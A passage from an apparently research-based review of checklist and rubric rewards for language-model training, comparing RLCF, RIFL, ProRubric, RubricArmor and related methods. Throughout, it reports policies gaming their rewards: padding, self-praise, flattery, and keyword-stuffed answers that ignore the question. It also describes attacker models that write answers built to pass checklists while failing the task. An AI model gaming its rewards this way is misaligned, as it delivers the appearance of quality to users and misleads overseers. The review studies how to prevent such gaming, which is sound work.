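| The same sentence, followed by instructions for poached and scrambled eggs | No | Yes |
| Paragraphs on altitude, egg size and freshness, but no time | Yes | Yes |

Criteria against both vagueness and excess are needed to single out the second answer, which is the one the user wanted. With only the criterion against vagueness, the second and third answers get the same score, so training doesn't reward the policy for leaving out the scrambled eggs. The criterion against excess alone doesn't separate the second answer from the first.

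Two of the principles that Sun and colleagues wrote against bad habits form such a pair. One discourages high-level advice without a concrete solution, and the other discourages needless teaching. They may have needed both because little else on the list of 14 principles they used to train the policy would have penalized a long, general answer. They had trained the reward model with ten principles, including one on concision and one on addressing the particular subject of the instruction, but neither of these is on the list of 14. It does include a principle in favor of educational content, another in favor of "extensive and relevant details", and a third in favor of a summary followed by numerous key points, each with a thorough analysis. If all 14 were equally likely to be selected, at least one of these three would come up for 55% of prompts, although two of them are worded for requests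 about information.

The reward also paid for length directly. For a response of n tokens, the bonus was

c × n / 1024

with c = 5 for general questions and c = −2 for reasoning questions, such as math problems. A general answer gained 2.5 at 512 tokens and 5 at 1,024, while a math solution of the same lengths lost 1 and 2. This does fit detail to the request, but crudely, since a question about a bus timetable earns the same bonus per token as one about the causes of a war. The formula also makes the bonus an unlikely cause of one habit, adding similar problems after a math solution, unless the preliminary runs used other settings.

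An example from Sun and colleagues' finished model suggests that the added principles did not eliminate needless teaching. The user asked what superposition means in quantum physics and how it relates to entanglement. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered in two paragraphs. Afterwards, it explained both ideas and their relationship, then added an unrequested section on applications in computing, cryptography and communication, followed by a summary. On a problem about remainders, the trained model fixed an error the earlier model had made and did not add a similar problem. Sun and colleagues chose these examples to show what training changed, so they may have seen the longer physics answer as an improvement.

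In some settings, extra teaching is the whole point. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026) describes an agent that probes students' understanding of introductory physics. The agent asks whether anything pushes a passenger forward on a bus moving at a steady speed. When a student correctly answers no, the agent changes only the floor, making it frictionless, and asks again. A judge with an ordinary criterion on detail could fail this reply for adding a problem the student didn't request, though adding it is the agent's job.

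A judge needs information about the setting to apply the criterion well. Viswanathan and colleagues' scoring prompt includes the instruction, the response and the checklist item. If a question about a drug dose doesn't mention that the user is a nurse, both the judge and the policy lack the information to determine how much explanation is enough.

### Tone

A response has a *fitting tone* when its manner suits the occasion and the reader. A criterion on tone helps counter a policy that has learned to use one manner everywhere because the judge rewards it. For example, an answer about coughing included a cheerful "Stay well!" twice.

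The word "match" in the universal requirement matters because other criteria on tone reward more of some quality. One principle in *Constitutional AI* is to choose the more friendly and amiable response. Sun and colleagues' list for training the policy includes a principle called Vivid, which calls for "vibrant, energetic language" in all interactions. A policy can keep earning more credit under such wording by becoming friendlier or livelier, even in a letter of condolence. If the tone has to match, the letter can lose credit for being too lively as well as too cold.

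*Constitutional AI* also has principles with built-in limits. One favors responses that show more ethical awareness, provided that they do not sound condescending or condemnatory, and another discourages preachy ones. Such limits work when a developer can predict how a quality will be overdone, as with lecturing in replies to harmful requests. This is harder to predict for tone in general, because the ways tone can go wrong vary with the occasion.

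Judges also have to decide how closely a response must match the request. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the user tells the model to speak as much like Elon Musk as possible and asks why we need to go to Mars. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote that it could not fully emulate a real person, then gave a general answer. The trained model took on the role and wrote in the first person as Musk, but it organized its answer into five labeled points with a summary at the end, and few people talk that way.

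A fitting tone can also hide weak content. A confident, professional answer with an invented statistic fully meets the tone half of the universal requirement. To train for honesty, Sun and colleagues used the principles that a model's expressed confidence should reflect its accuracy and that the model should not imitate how experts respond unless it has verified information.

#### Flattery and requests for praise

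*Flattery* is praise given regardless of merit. One way to recognize it is to ask whether the response could contain the same praise if the user had submitted worse work. A response can be friendly without flattery, as in "Thanks for sending this. The second paragraph repeats the first."

*Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* describes an attempt to remove praise from a physics agent's replies. The first version of the prompt listed phrases the agent must never use, but the agent then praised students more. The list seems to have given the model examples of the tone it was supposed to avoid. The new prompt replaced the list with a small set of permitted openings and the principle that nobody should be able to tell from the agent's reply whether the student had answered correctly. In a test designed to draw praise, none of the agent's 16 replies across eight sessions contained any.

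The test is small, and the permitted openings, rather than the principle, could explain the result. The list may also have failed only because it was in the model's own prompt. During training, a criterion usually goes into the judge's prompt, which the policy does not see, so a list of forbidden phrases could not prime the policy in the same way. But the policy could still earn full credit with praise that the list did not forbid.

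Any criterion on tone is hard to get right when users ask for praise. Suppose someone shares the first chapter of a novel and writes, "Tell me you love it." The instruction calls for friendliness, so a glowing reply matches it, and the checklist probably has an item on whether the text praises the chapter. A reply can therefore score 1 even if it would suit any chapter equally well. But a criterion that bans praise would also penalize a retirement toast, where the user asked for praise.

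A more useful criterion would require any praise of the user's work to name something true and specific about it, such as quick dialogue in the kitchen scene. This lets the model be warm without inventing merit. It doesn't settle whether the reply should mention that the ending is rushed. If the user writes for pleasure, the directness criterion counts against volunteering it. If the user is about to send the chapter to publishers, leaving it out could do them a lot of harm, and the model may not be able to tell from the request which case applies.

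### Two demands in one item

Viswanathan and colleagues want each checklist item to cover one aspect of quality, but their universal requirement covers both directness and tone. Judges often credit a compound item when a response meets only part of it, so they may pass a response that is direct but has the wrong tone, or one that has the right tone but is not direct. This is an inference, since Viswanathan and colleagues did not compare the combined requirement with two separate ones.

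The judge gives scores from 0 to 100, which allows for partial credit, but its prompt does not determine how much to give. A condolence letter that is direct but far too breezy could get 75, the score for a response with "room for minor improvements", or 0, the score when one element critically undermines the purpose. If directness and tone were separate items of equal weight, the letter would get 100 for directness and 0 for tone, an average of 50.

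Joining the demands could also affect which pairs of responses RLCF uses for training, since RLCF keeps the pairs that differ most on a single item. Suppose two condolence letters are equally direct, but only one has the right tone. They could differ by 100 points on a separate item for tone. On the joined item, they would differ by 50 points if the judge gave half credit for each demand, and RLCF would be more likely to discard the pair. The policy would then train on fewer pairs that differ only in tone or only in directness.

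### How well judges apply the criteria

The scoring prompt gives the judge little guidance on directness or tone. The judge must consider both for every item, but the prompt ends with an instruction to ignore aspects of quality that the item does not imply. For an item on whether a text contains the word "dense", it is unclear which instruction the judge should follow.

The prompt illustrates the scale with five sample answers to the question about a vegan meat substitute, all graded on factual detail. None illustrates a poor score for directness or tone. The top-scoring answer ends by remarking that mushrooms "don't look cute as babies", which is plainly a joke, but the prompt describes the answer as failing to be humorous. Judges will probably disagree about tone too, if the prompt's writers and an ordinary reader can disagree about whether a line is funny.

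Benchmark results give little evidence of whether the requirement improved tone. On FollowBench's style constraints, the share of responses that met every constraint rose from 87.3% before training to 90.7% with RLCF. But the share also reached 90.7% when Viswanathan and colleagues removed the judge and scored responses only with programs, which cannot assess whether a tone fits. The rise therefore doesn't seem to depend on the tone half of the requirement, and may come from other items or be noise.

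The evidence on directness is also indirect, because neither AlpacaEval nor Arena-Hard counts overviews or unnecessary passages. If the policy had mainly learned to pad its responses, its gains should shrink after a correction for length. The gain on AlpacaEval fell from 2.7 points to 0.9 after such a correction, but the gain on Arena-Hard rose from 3.3 points to 5.6 after a correction for both length and formatting.

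A different concern with Sun and colleagues' reward model is what happens when criteria conflict. To create its training data, they had a language model compare two responses under several principles, then labeled as better the response favored by the principle with the largest difference between the two. Suppose a long answer leads by 3 points on comprehensiveness but trails by 2 on concision and by 2 on fluency. It is labeled as better, although it scores lower on two of the three principles and has a lower total. A reward model trained on such labels may learn not to penalize modest padding when the extra text adds a lot of coverage. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that balancing conflicting principles can have unexpected results, and that some tasks may need their own principles.

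### Judges that prefer AI-written prose

Criteria like "fitting detail" leave much to the judge's taste. In September 2026, researchers at Meta tested the taste of model judges on scientific writing. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that they removed one section from a published computer science paper, such as the abstract or introduction, and had a model write a replacement. A judge model then compared the replacement with the original, seeing the two in both orders. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as writer and as judge.

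The judges preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. When GPT-5.6 first wrote a set of grading criteria for each task, the AI-written section scored higher every time. Length does not explain much of this, because the researchers told the writers in the main test to stay within about 15% of the original's word count. Early replacements had been two or three times as long as the originals.

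Meta's explanation is that the criteria tended to penalize experts for deliberate omissions and to reward breadth and fluent prose. Deciding what to leave out is a large part of getting the detail right, so a judge that counts every omission as a fault will misapply any criterion on detail. But the judges in this study had no criterion on detail, and a clear instruction about omissions might have changed some verdicts.

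The finding also depends on the assumption that the experts' sections were better. That is plausible, because the experts knew their own work and had revised it for publication. But the human ratings that Novaknown describes compare two models with each other, so they do not test the assumption.

In Meta's remedy, *Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics* (RL-XAR), researchers collect passages by experts, generate AI-written alternatives and score both. They revise the instructions for writing the grading criteria until the experts' passages score higher, train a writer on the resulting criteria, and repeat the process with the improved writer. Each task still has its own criteria, but the revised instructions shape all of them, so a lesson such as "do not penalize deliberate omissions" can apply to every task without becoming a separate general criterion.

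In a preliminary check, the experts' lead over the AI-written sections rose from −4.2 to +2.76 over seven rounds of revision, turning positive in the fourth. The researchers measured this on papers they had not used for the revisions, so the change is more than a product of the method, but there were only five such papers. Criteria chosen because they favor human text could also reward signs of human authorship that have little to do with quality.

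The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B as a writer. On a scale where human writing scores 10, its paper sections scored 9.60 under the least favorable of three sets of learned criteria. Its score for stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2, but its score for Wikipedia articles rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, compared with 7.9 for GPT-5.6. Meta attributes the weak result partly to the judge used in training and acknowledges that the learned criteria may favor its own model.

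People judged only 38 comparisons. In 18 of them, the researchers read sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model had written each one, and preferred the trained model's version 16 times. In the other 20, readers preferred the trained model's story 19 times. These results are unlikely to be due to chance, though the raters in the first group had also developed the method. One difference they noticed was that the trained model was more direct. It kept closer to the purpose of an introduction, while the untrained model often condensed the whole paper into one.

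## Adding general criteria to the score, or scoring by them alone

A general criterion, such as "the response answers directly", can affect the reward in four ways. It can be one more weighted item on the checklist, as in RLCF. It can be a requirement, so that a response that fails it gets no reward. It can be a separate overall score that a formula combines with the checklist score. Or the developer can drop the checklist and use general criteria alone.

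This choice can decide which response scores higher. The checklist for the question about dyspraxia in the fire service has five items with weights of 100, 90, 80, 75 and 75, a total of 420. The universal requirement, which is the general criterion here, adds 100. Suppose two responses get the following invented scores. The first is an overview that touches on every point, and it averages 90 on the checklist's own items (C in the table) but gets only 10 on the universal requirement (G). The second answers directly but covers less, and its scores are 70 for C and 90 for G.

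| Design | Reward | Overview | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more item, with weight 100 | (420C + 100G) / 520 | 74.6 | 73.8 |
| A condition | C if the response passes, otherwise 0 | 0 | 70 |
| A separate score that counts equally | (C + G) / 2 | 50 | 80 |
| General criteria alone | G | 10 | 90 |

The overview wins only under the first design, which is the one RLCF uses.

### One more weighted item

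The overview scores 20 points higher on items with a total weight of 420, and the direct answer scores 80 points higher on the requirement. The direct answer therefore gets the higher overall score only if the requirement's weight is above 105 (20 × 420 ÷ 80). RLCF's weight of 100 is slightly below that, so the overview scores higher.

With these scores, the requirement must always carry more than a quarter of the checklist's total weight. A weight of 100 is more than enough for the Spanish translation, where the two items add up to 200. The medical checklists that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed are much longer, at about 26 items. On a list of 26 items with a weight of 100 each, the requirement would need a weight above 650. At 100, it makes up 3.7% of the total, compared with 19% on the dyspraxia list.

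DPO uses only the order of the two responses, so a lead of 0.8 points has the same effect as a larger one. RLCF would probably also select this pair for training, because the responses differ by 80 points on one item, the universal requirement. That item is supposed to discourage overviews, but here it would help select a pair that teaches the policy to write them.

GRPO also magnifies small differences in reward. In a group of half overviews and half direct answers, the advantages are +1 and −1, however close the rewards are. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, avoid this by subtracting the group mean and multiplying by 6, without dividing by the standard deviation. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, the advantages would then be about +0.02 and −0.02, so the update would still favor overviews, but only very slightly.

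RLCF probably gives overviews less credit than this example does. Its scoring prompt mentions directness for every item, so an overview should lose some points across the list. If the overview averaged 89 on the items instead of 90, the direct answer would score higher.

The dyspraxia checklist also has its own items on concision and irrelevant information, with a combined weight of 150. Like the universal requirement, these items penalize padding. They don't penalize an overview, which can be short and entirely on topic, and they may even favor it over a fuller answer. On this checklist, the universal requirement therefore mainly adds the demand that the response do what the user asked.

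#### Weights and actual influence

An item's influence also depends on how far apart the judge's scores are. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge can correctly separate good responses from bad ones on every criterion but leave a wide gap on some and a narrow gap on others. Criteria with equal weights then have unequal effects. If the judge gave the overview 45 for directness and the direct answer 85, the gap would be 40 points instead of 80, and the requirement would need a weight above 210. Judges may well use a narrow range for directness and tone, which are harder to score than the presence of a word.

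Yes/no scoring makes every gap the same size. If 50 or more counts as a pass, and both responses get at least 50 on each of the five items, the overview fails only the requirement and earns 420 / 520, or 81%, while the direct answer earns 100%. But all responses that pass everything tie, however much they differ in quality, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* names frequent ties as the main drawback of yes/no scoring.

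*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stretches the scores instead. If a group's scores on one criterion lie on both sides of a threshold, the lowest becomes 0, the highest becomes 1, and the rest keep their relative positions. If they all lie on one side, the scores stretch over only the lower or upper half of the scale, so a group that failed entirely cannot receive full credit. Stretching would give directness its full weight in a group where the judge's scores were bunched together. It would also magnify random differences, because scores of 0.49 and 0.51 around a threshold of 0.5 become 0 and 1.

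### A condition that the response must pass

Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL), the method of He and colleagues, rewards a response only if it passes every checklist item and two general criteria, that it is clean and that it is complete. A response that meets the whole checklist but breaks off in the last sentence gets no reward, whether the checklist has two items or 26.

He and colleagues compared this all-or-nothing reward with a fractional one, the share of items passed, and with a hybrid that averages the two. The table gives the percentage of responses that met every item on their benchmark, AdvancedIF. The last column is recalculated from the three categories.

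| Training reward | Single-turn | Multi-turn | System prompts | Reported average | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 | 52.8 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 | 53.6 |

He and colleagues conclude that stricter rewards work better, since the reported averages rise from fractional to hybrid to all-or-nothing. But the hybrid's scores in the three categories average 52.8, not the reported 55.7. The reported figure is the same as the hybrid's single-turn score, so it may be a copying error. If 52.8 is right, the hybrid did worse than the fractional reward, and the averages don't rise steadily with strictness.

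The fractional row is also odd, because it has the best multi-turn score in the table but a single-turn score 11 points lower than before training. All the other rows have higher scores on single-turn requests than on multi-turn ones, so this row's two scores may be swapped. The average would be the same either way.

All-or-nothing scoring still has a clear lead on average. Part of that lead probably comes from the benchmark, which also gives credit only when a response meets every item, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison applies each scoring rule to the whole list, so it does not test whether the two general criteria work better as vetoes than as ordinary items.

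#### The cost of a sparse reward

All-or-nothing rewards give GRPO nothing to learn from when every response in a group fails. Suppose a response must pass eight checklist items and two general criteria, and has a 60% chance of passing each, independently of the others. It has a 0.6% chance of passing all ten, so only about 9% of groups of 16 contain a response that earns a reward. If the chance of passing each is 90%, the chance of passing all ten is 35%, and nearly every group has both passes and failures.

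Rewarding a response only when it meets every checklist item suits policies that are already good at the task. Before RIFL training, Llama 4 Maverick met every item for about half of AdvancedIF's prompts. The untrained medical policy in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments met about a quarter of its items on lists of around 26, so it would almost never have earned a reward under this rule.

The all-or-nothing reward also penalizes a response more when the judge wrongly fails an item. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of the items that a response meets, a response that meets all ten items has only a 60% chance of passing. With the fractional reward, it would lose 5% of its score on average. He and colleagues suspect the opposite, that errors on single items make the fractional reward noisier, but they did not measure the noise in either reward.

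#### Vetoes for a few criteria only

A developer can keep the weighted average for the checklist and reserve the veto for certain criteria. *CARE* (2026) does this with criteria that target reward hacking, each of which the judge scores as 0 or 1:

reward = (weighted score on the criteria) × (product of the scores on the anti-hacking criteria)

Failing a single anti-hacking criterion makes the product 0. A weakness in ordinary quality, such as coherence or relevance to the task, does not by itself make the product 0, so a response can make up for it elsewhere.

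The product also changes how much directness affects the reward. When the universal requirement is an item on the dyspraxia list, passing it adds 100 / 520, or 0.19, whatever else the response contains. If it is a veto instead, passing it adds the whole checklist score, which is 0.7 for the direct answer but only 0.2 for a response that meets few items, so the veto has the least effect on poor responses. If every response in a group fails the requirement, all the rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from that group, even if the responses differ on the checklist.

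A veto also turns a small difference in judgment into a large difference in reward. With a pass mark of 50, a response loses its whole reward if its tone scores 49 but none of it if its tone scores 51. A veto is reasonable for faults that a judge can reliably recognize, but much less so for tone, since careful readers disagree about what tone is fitting.

Yu and colleagues mostly follow this division in training a model to answer questions about images. A response gets a reward of 0 if it repeats itself in a loop or mixes languages, which are faults in any response, or if it exceeds the length limit. Checklist items are either essential or additional. The weighted sum counts only if the response fails no essential item and partially meets at most one, and additional items can then raise the score. Across 15 benchmarks, the model scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with rewards based only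 on checking the final answer, depending on the training data. That gain comes from the whole method, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the vetoes alone.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applies vetoes within parts of the checklist. Its method, ProRubric, divides the items into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A response earns a group's weight only if it meets every item in the group and avoids a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. The judge gives one verdict per group. Like general criteria, these failure clauses cover harmful behavior that no item forbids, but each clause is specific to one instruction.

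The paper tested the clauses by scoring edited responses. Adding a needless high-risk test to a response barely changed the ordinary checklist reward. It lowered the reward by 1.4 points when the items were only grouped and by 5.8 points with ProRubric. Only the ProRubric effect is clearly larger than noise.

In training, ProRubric raised the medical policy's score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8. Grouping alone raised it to 34.9, so the failure clauses and the rewritten group descriptions together added about two points. The score with ProRubric was still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

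### A separate overall score

A judge that reads the whole response can notice a fault that no checklist item covers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one variant kept the medical checklist but had the judge score the response against the whole list at once instead of item by item. Without grouping or failure clauses, this recovered nearly 40% of the loss on the physicians' criteria, about as much as ProRubric did. The judge may have given the crucial advice more than its nominal weight, or marked responses down for burying it.

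Other methods keep the item scores and add a separate judgment of the response as a whole.

#### When constraints crowd out the task

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models on requests with added constraints, such as a minimum length or certain keywords. Programs checked the constraints exactly, and the reward did not depend on whether the response did the task.

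In one example, the user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit, and also wants at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted sections. The trained model repeatedly prints the keywords in bold and never mentions the price. The reward didn't check whether the response answered the question. A more accurate judge would not have helped, because programs did the checking.

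Pyatkin and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate responses against the prompts with the constraints removed, and it rated the trained model lower than the model before training. The difference somewhat overstates the loss of quality, because even the best recipe that never repeats a word will look strange to a judge who doesn't know about the constraint.

Their remedy adds a score S from a preference model. If V is the reward from the constraints, the final reward is

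- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less
- V if V is 0 or less

They chose 7 because it is close to the preference model's average score. If each constraint is worth 1, a response that meets three constraints but has a low preference score earns 2.5, while one that meets two and has a high preference score earns 3. The difference between a high and a low preference score is therefore worth one and a half constraints. This amount is fixed, so it counts for less when a request has many constraints, just as an item with a fixed weight would.

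| Training reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraints and preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

IFBench, unlike IFEval, tests kinds of constraints that the model did not see in training. The preference model recovered 10.3 of the 12.2 points lost on the ordinary requests in AlpacaEval 2, but the gain on IFBench fell from 19.1 points to 4.5. That is a bigger drop than Pyatkin and colleagues suggest when they call the scores slightly lower.

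The combined run also stopped after 1,100 steps, while the paper's training runs typically took about 2,000. Some of the difference on all three benchmarks could therefore be due to shorter training rather than the preference model.

#### Combining a checklist with an overall score

Weng and colleagues combine three scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The checklist score s_r is a weighted average, with half credit for items that a response partly meets. The score s_c is the share of explicit constraints that pass a program's check, and s_g is a judge's overall rating. The reward is

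R = (s_r + s_c + α s_g) / (2 + α)

or (s_r + α s_g) / (1 + α) if a program cannot check anything in the request. The prompt for generating checklists discourages vague items such as "overall high-quality response", which leaves broad judgments to the overall score.

Without a program check, this design differs from the first only in the weight it gives the general score. Multiplying that score by α is the same as adding a checklist item whose weight is α times the total weight of the other items. The general score therefore keeps the same share of the reward as the checklist gets longer. With α = 1, it makes up half the reward for a list of 26 items, while RLCF's universal requirement would make up 3.7%.

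During training, however, α falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 steps. Weng and colleagues reason that responses differ greatly in overall quality at first but become more alike, so the checklist is more informative later. If the overview and the direct answer had the same scores as before, the reward would favor the direct answer until α reached 0.25 at step 600, and then favor the overview again.

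This schedule removes the general score when it may be most needed. With a weak judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' policies began to decline only after about step 200, and self-praise in Wang and colleagues' planted runs rose sharply after step 450. Step counts are not directly comparable between setups, but in both cases the policy took time to find what it could exploit. Weng and colleagues did not test a constant α or any other schedule.

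For the overall score, the prompt requires the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, but explicitly makes depth and level of detail optional. This may keep the judge from rewarding length, but it also gives the judge less reason to mark down a vague response.

#### What the overall score added

Weng and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with different rewards and kept the training prompts, settings and budget the same.

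| Training reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Overall score only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Checklist only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Checklist and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Checklist, overall score and programs | 69.2 | 59.3 |

Adding the overall score to the checklist raised IFEval by 1.0 point and WritingBench by 0.5. The average, which also includes IFBench, rose from 47.2 to 47.8. These gains may be noise, since repeated measurements of the checklist-only policy varied by about as much, with standard deviations of 1.0 on IFEval and 0.5 on WritingBench. Adding the programs raised the average by a further 2.1 points.

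The overall score looks much more useful in tests without training. On RewardBench 2, the judge got 80.0 with the overall score, 77.0 with the checklist and 84.7 with both. The overall score may have helped less in training because GRPO compares responses from a single policy, which are probably more alike than the responses in such a test. Another possible reason is that α fell during training, so the overall score counted for only half as much on average and for nothing at the end.

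Non-expert annotators also compared the policy trained with all three scores against the untrained one on 150 prompts. The majority of three annotators preferred the trained policy on 76 prompts and the untrained one on 13, and called the rest ties. This is evidence that the full reward improved responses in ways readers notice, but it doesn't separate the effect of the overall score from that of the checklist.

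### General criteria without a checklist

Dropping the checklist would simplify training and reduce the computation it needs, because there would be no lists to generate and a judge could rate each response once instead of once per item. It would also remove the presence items that encourage policies to keep adding content.

The case for general criteria is strongest on ordinary requests. Training on UltraFeedback's four fixed qualities beat checklist training (RLCF) on AlpacaEval after correction for length, and nearly matched it on Arena-Hard, scoring 47.9 against 48.4 after correction for length and formatting. RLCF did better on requests with many constraints.

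Viswanathan and colleagues trained a baseline on one overall score, which is close to training on the universal requirement alone. This baseline did much worse. The trained policy scored lower than the untrained one on all five benchmarks, though the difference on Arena-Hard was only 0.3 points and reversed after correcting for length and formatting.

Weng and colleagues' results are more favorable to a single overall score. It raised IFEval scores almost exactly as much as the checklist did, probably because a capable judge can read the constraints in the request. But it raised writing scores by only 2.8 points, compared with 7.5 for the checklist. The judge's ability seems to matter. In their tests without training, the overall score beat the checklist when Qwen3.5-35B was the judge, but with the older Qwen3-30B the checklist did better, 72.2 to 66.3.

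Judges using five general qualities preferred Mahmoud and colleagues' untrained medical model to the one trained on checklists, so checklist training did badly by those qualities. This is the strongest apparent argument for dropping the checklist, but it doesn't show that training on the five qualities would work better. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy that way, and such a policy could also have exploited the qualities it was scored on. Sun and colleagues' policy developed self-praise and overviews without any checklist.

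Gunjal and colleagues' four fixed statements also did worse than their checklists. The evidence supports scoring by general criteria alone as a workable option for ordinary requests with a capable judge, but not as a replacement for checklists when a request has many requirements or depends on specialist facts.

### Which experiments isolate a general criterion

To measure what a general criterion contributes, a developer has to train twice, with and without it, and change nothing else. The table shows how close several papers come to this.

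| Work | General criterion | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Universal requirement | None | None |
| Sun and colleagues | Principles against bad habits, such as self-praise | Reward model with different principles | Better response preferred in 89.8% of pairs with added praise, up from 17.3% |
| He and colleagues | Clean and complete response | Training with and without, compared by reading | Less self-praise, but no count |
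| Pyatkin and colleagues | Preference model's score | Training with and without, probably for different lengths of time | AlpacaEval 2 up 10.3 points, IFBench down 14.6 |
| Weng and colleagues | Overall score | Training with and without, other settings equal | Average up 0.6 points |

The RLCF paper, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, does not test the universal requirement in its main text or appendices. The appendices cover how response pairs are selected and give the prompts for scoring and for writing the checking programs.

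He and colleagues ran the right experiment but did not count how many responses contained self-praise. Sun and colleagues measured the effect only on the reward model.

Only Weng and colleagues' comparison both keeps the other training settings equal and reports scores for the policy. But it tests a broad judgment of helpfulness, relevance and accuracy rather than a criterion aimed at a particular form of gaming. IFEval, IFBench and WritingBench also do not count overviews, self-praise or repeated content. A general criterion could halve the number of responses with those faults while hardly changing the scores, so the gain of 0.6 points is not evidence that such criteria are useless.

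## Repairing the checklist instead of adding general criteria

When a poor answer earns full marks, a developer can treat this as evidence that the checklist is defective and repair it. On this view, a general criterion only compensates for a checklist that was badly written or that nobody updated as the policy changed. Candidate-based generation, which provides weak responses to the model before it writes the checklist, is an early version of this approach. Newer methods search for defects more deliberately, either before training or at every training step.

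### Attacking the checklist before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have language models try to cheat each checklist before any policy trains on it. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats four steps for up to seven rounds:

1. An attacker model tries to write an answer that passes every item but fails the task, and it names the flaw.
2. A judge grades the answer on each item. If the answer passes them all, a quality judge that sees neither the list nor the scores decides whether the flaw is real and does substantial harm.
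3. A repair model makes the smallest change to the list that would catch this flaw and similar ones.
4. The judge grades the same answer again. The new list replaces the old one only if the answer now fails an item and a reviewing model approves the change.

In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original checklist checks only the name, so the answer earns full marks. The repaired checklist also checks the location.

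Yang and colleagues tested how often a checklist gives the better of two answers the higher score. Across nine test sets, lists written directly from the instruction did so 70.1% of the time, and repaired lists 77.1%. Repair barely lengthened the lists, from 4.4 to 4.7 items on one benchmark. Most of the gain depended on having a written bad answer that the list scored too highly. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers with no deliberate flaw.

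They then trained three policies on 2,000 WildChat instructions. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-controlled AlpacaEval score was 28.9 before training, 30.2 with the original lists and 33.6 with the repaired ones. On the communication items of HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 52.7, 53.2 and 56.3. This suggests that repaired lists can improve communication even without a general criterion. But the training lasted only about 47 updates of 128 instructions each, and the declines that Mahmoud and colleagues saw began after about 200 steps, so this experiment did not test whether repaired lists withstand long training.

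RubricArmor can fill gaps in a list and clarify vague items that could cause judging errors. It is less suited to catching padding, because a flaw counts only if it substantially harms the task, and a second sign-off probably doesn't. The protection against self-praise comes from the judge's prompt, which instructs the judge to grade the answer itself and not the answer's claims of compliance. Yang and colleagues used this prompt with every list they compared.

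### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward's mistakes matter most among the responses it scores highest. Suppose the reward ranks all of the original model's responses to an instruction from 0 to 1. Let u be a response's rank and q(u) its true quality, also ranked from 0 to 1. If training balances reward against drift from the original model, the ideal result is to multiply each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(u/β), where a smaller β allows more drift. The average true quality after training is then

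∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

With β = 0.1, the trained policy draws 63% of its responses from the top tenth of the ranking and less than 1% from the bottom half. If the ranking is correct, average quality is 0.90. Reversing the order of the bottom half leaves the average at 0.90, while reversing the top half lowers it to 0.60.

A response that games its checklist gets a top score despite its poor quality, which is the harmful kind of error. But the theorem applies only loosely to checklists, because it assumes that no two responses tie, and lists of yes/no items produce many ties.

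Zhang and colleagues designed their method to break ties between excellent answers. GPT-4.1 writes a checklist, and strong models supply a pool of answers. In each round, a judge scores the pool, and GPT-4.1 revises the checklist to separate the two top-scoring answers. In a medical example, two answers correctly diagnose a blood clot behind the eyes, and both score 18 out of 20. The revised checklist adds an item on urgent imaging, among other changes, and the scores become 25 and 22 out of 27.

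With the revised list, the judge also credits the winning answer for noting that other cranial nerves may be affected, but the answer as printed does not mention them. Unless the paper shortened the answer, the judge made an error despite the revision.

The table shows the results in medicine for Qwen3-8B-Base. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Checklist used in training | Win rate (%) | HealthBench |
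|---|---|---|
| Written from the instruction alone | 21.7 | 0.300 |
| Revised with one pair of good answers | 22.4 | 0.291 |
| Revised with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5 | 0.316 |
| Revised with four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4 | 0.335 |
| The same, with answers from 16 models | 34.4 | 0.351 |

The refined checklists' greater accuracy in comparing strong responses explains only part of the improvement. On pairs of strong responses, checklists refined using four pairs of excellent responses agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 49.2% of the time, up from 40.3% for the initial checklists, with ties counted as errors. Drawing the excellent responses from 16 models lowered agreement slightly, to 47.9%, but produced a better policy. In longer training runs, the refined checklists delayed the decline in quality but did not prevent it.

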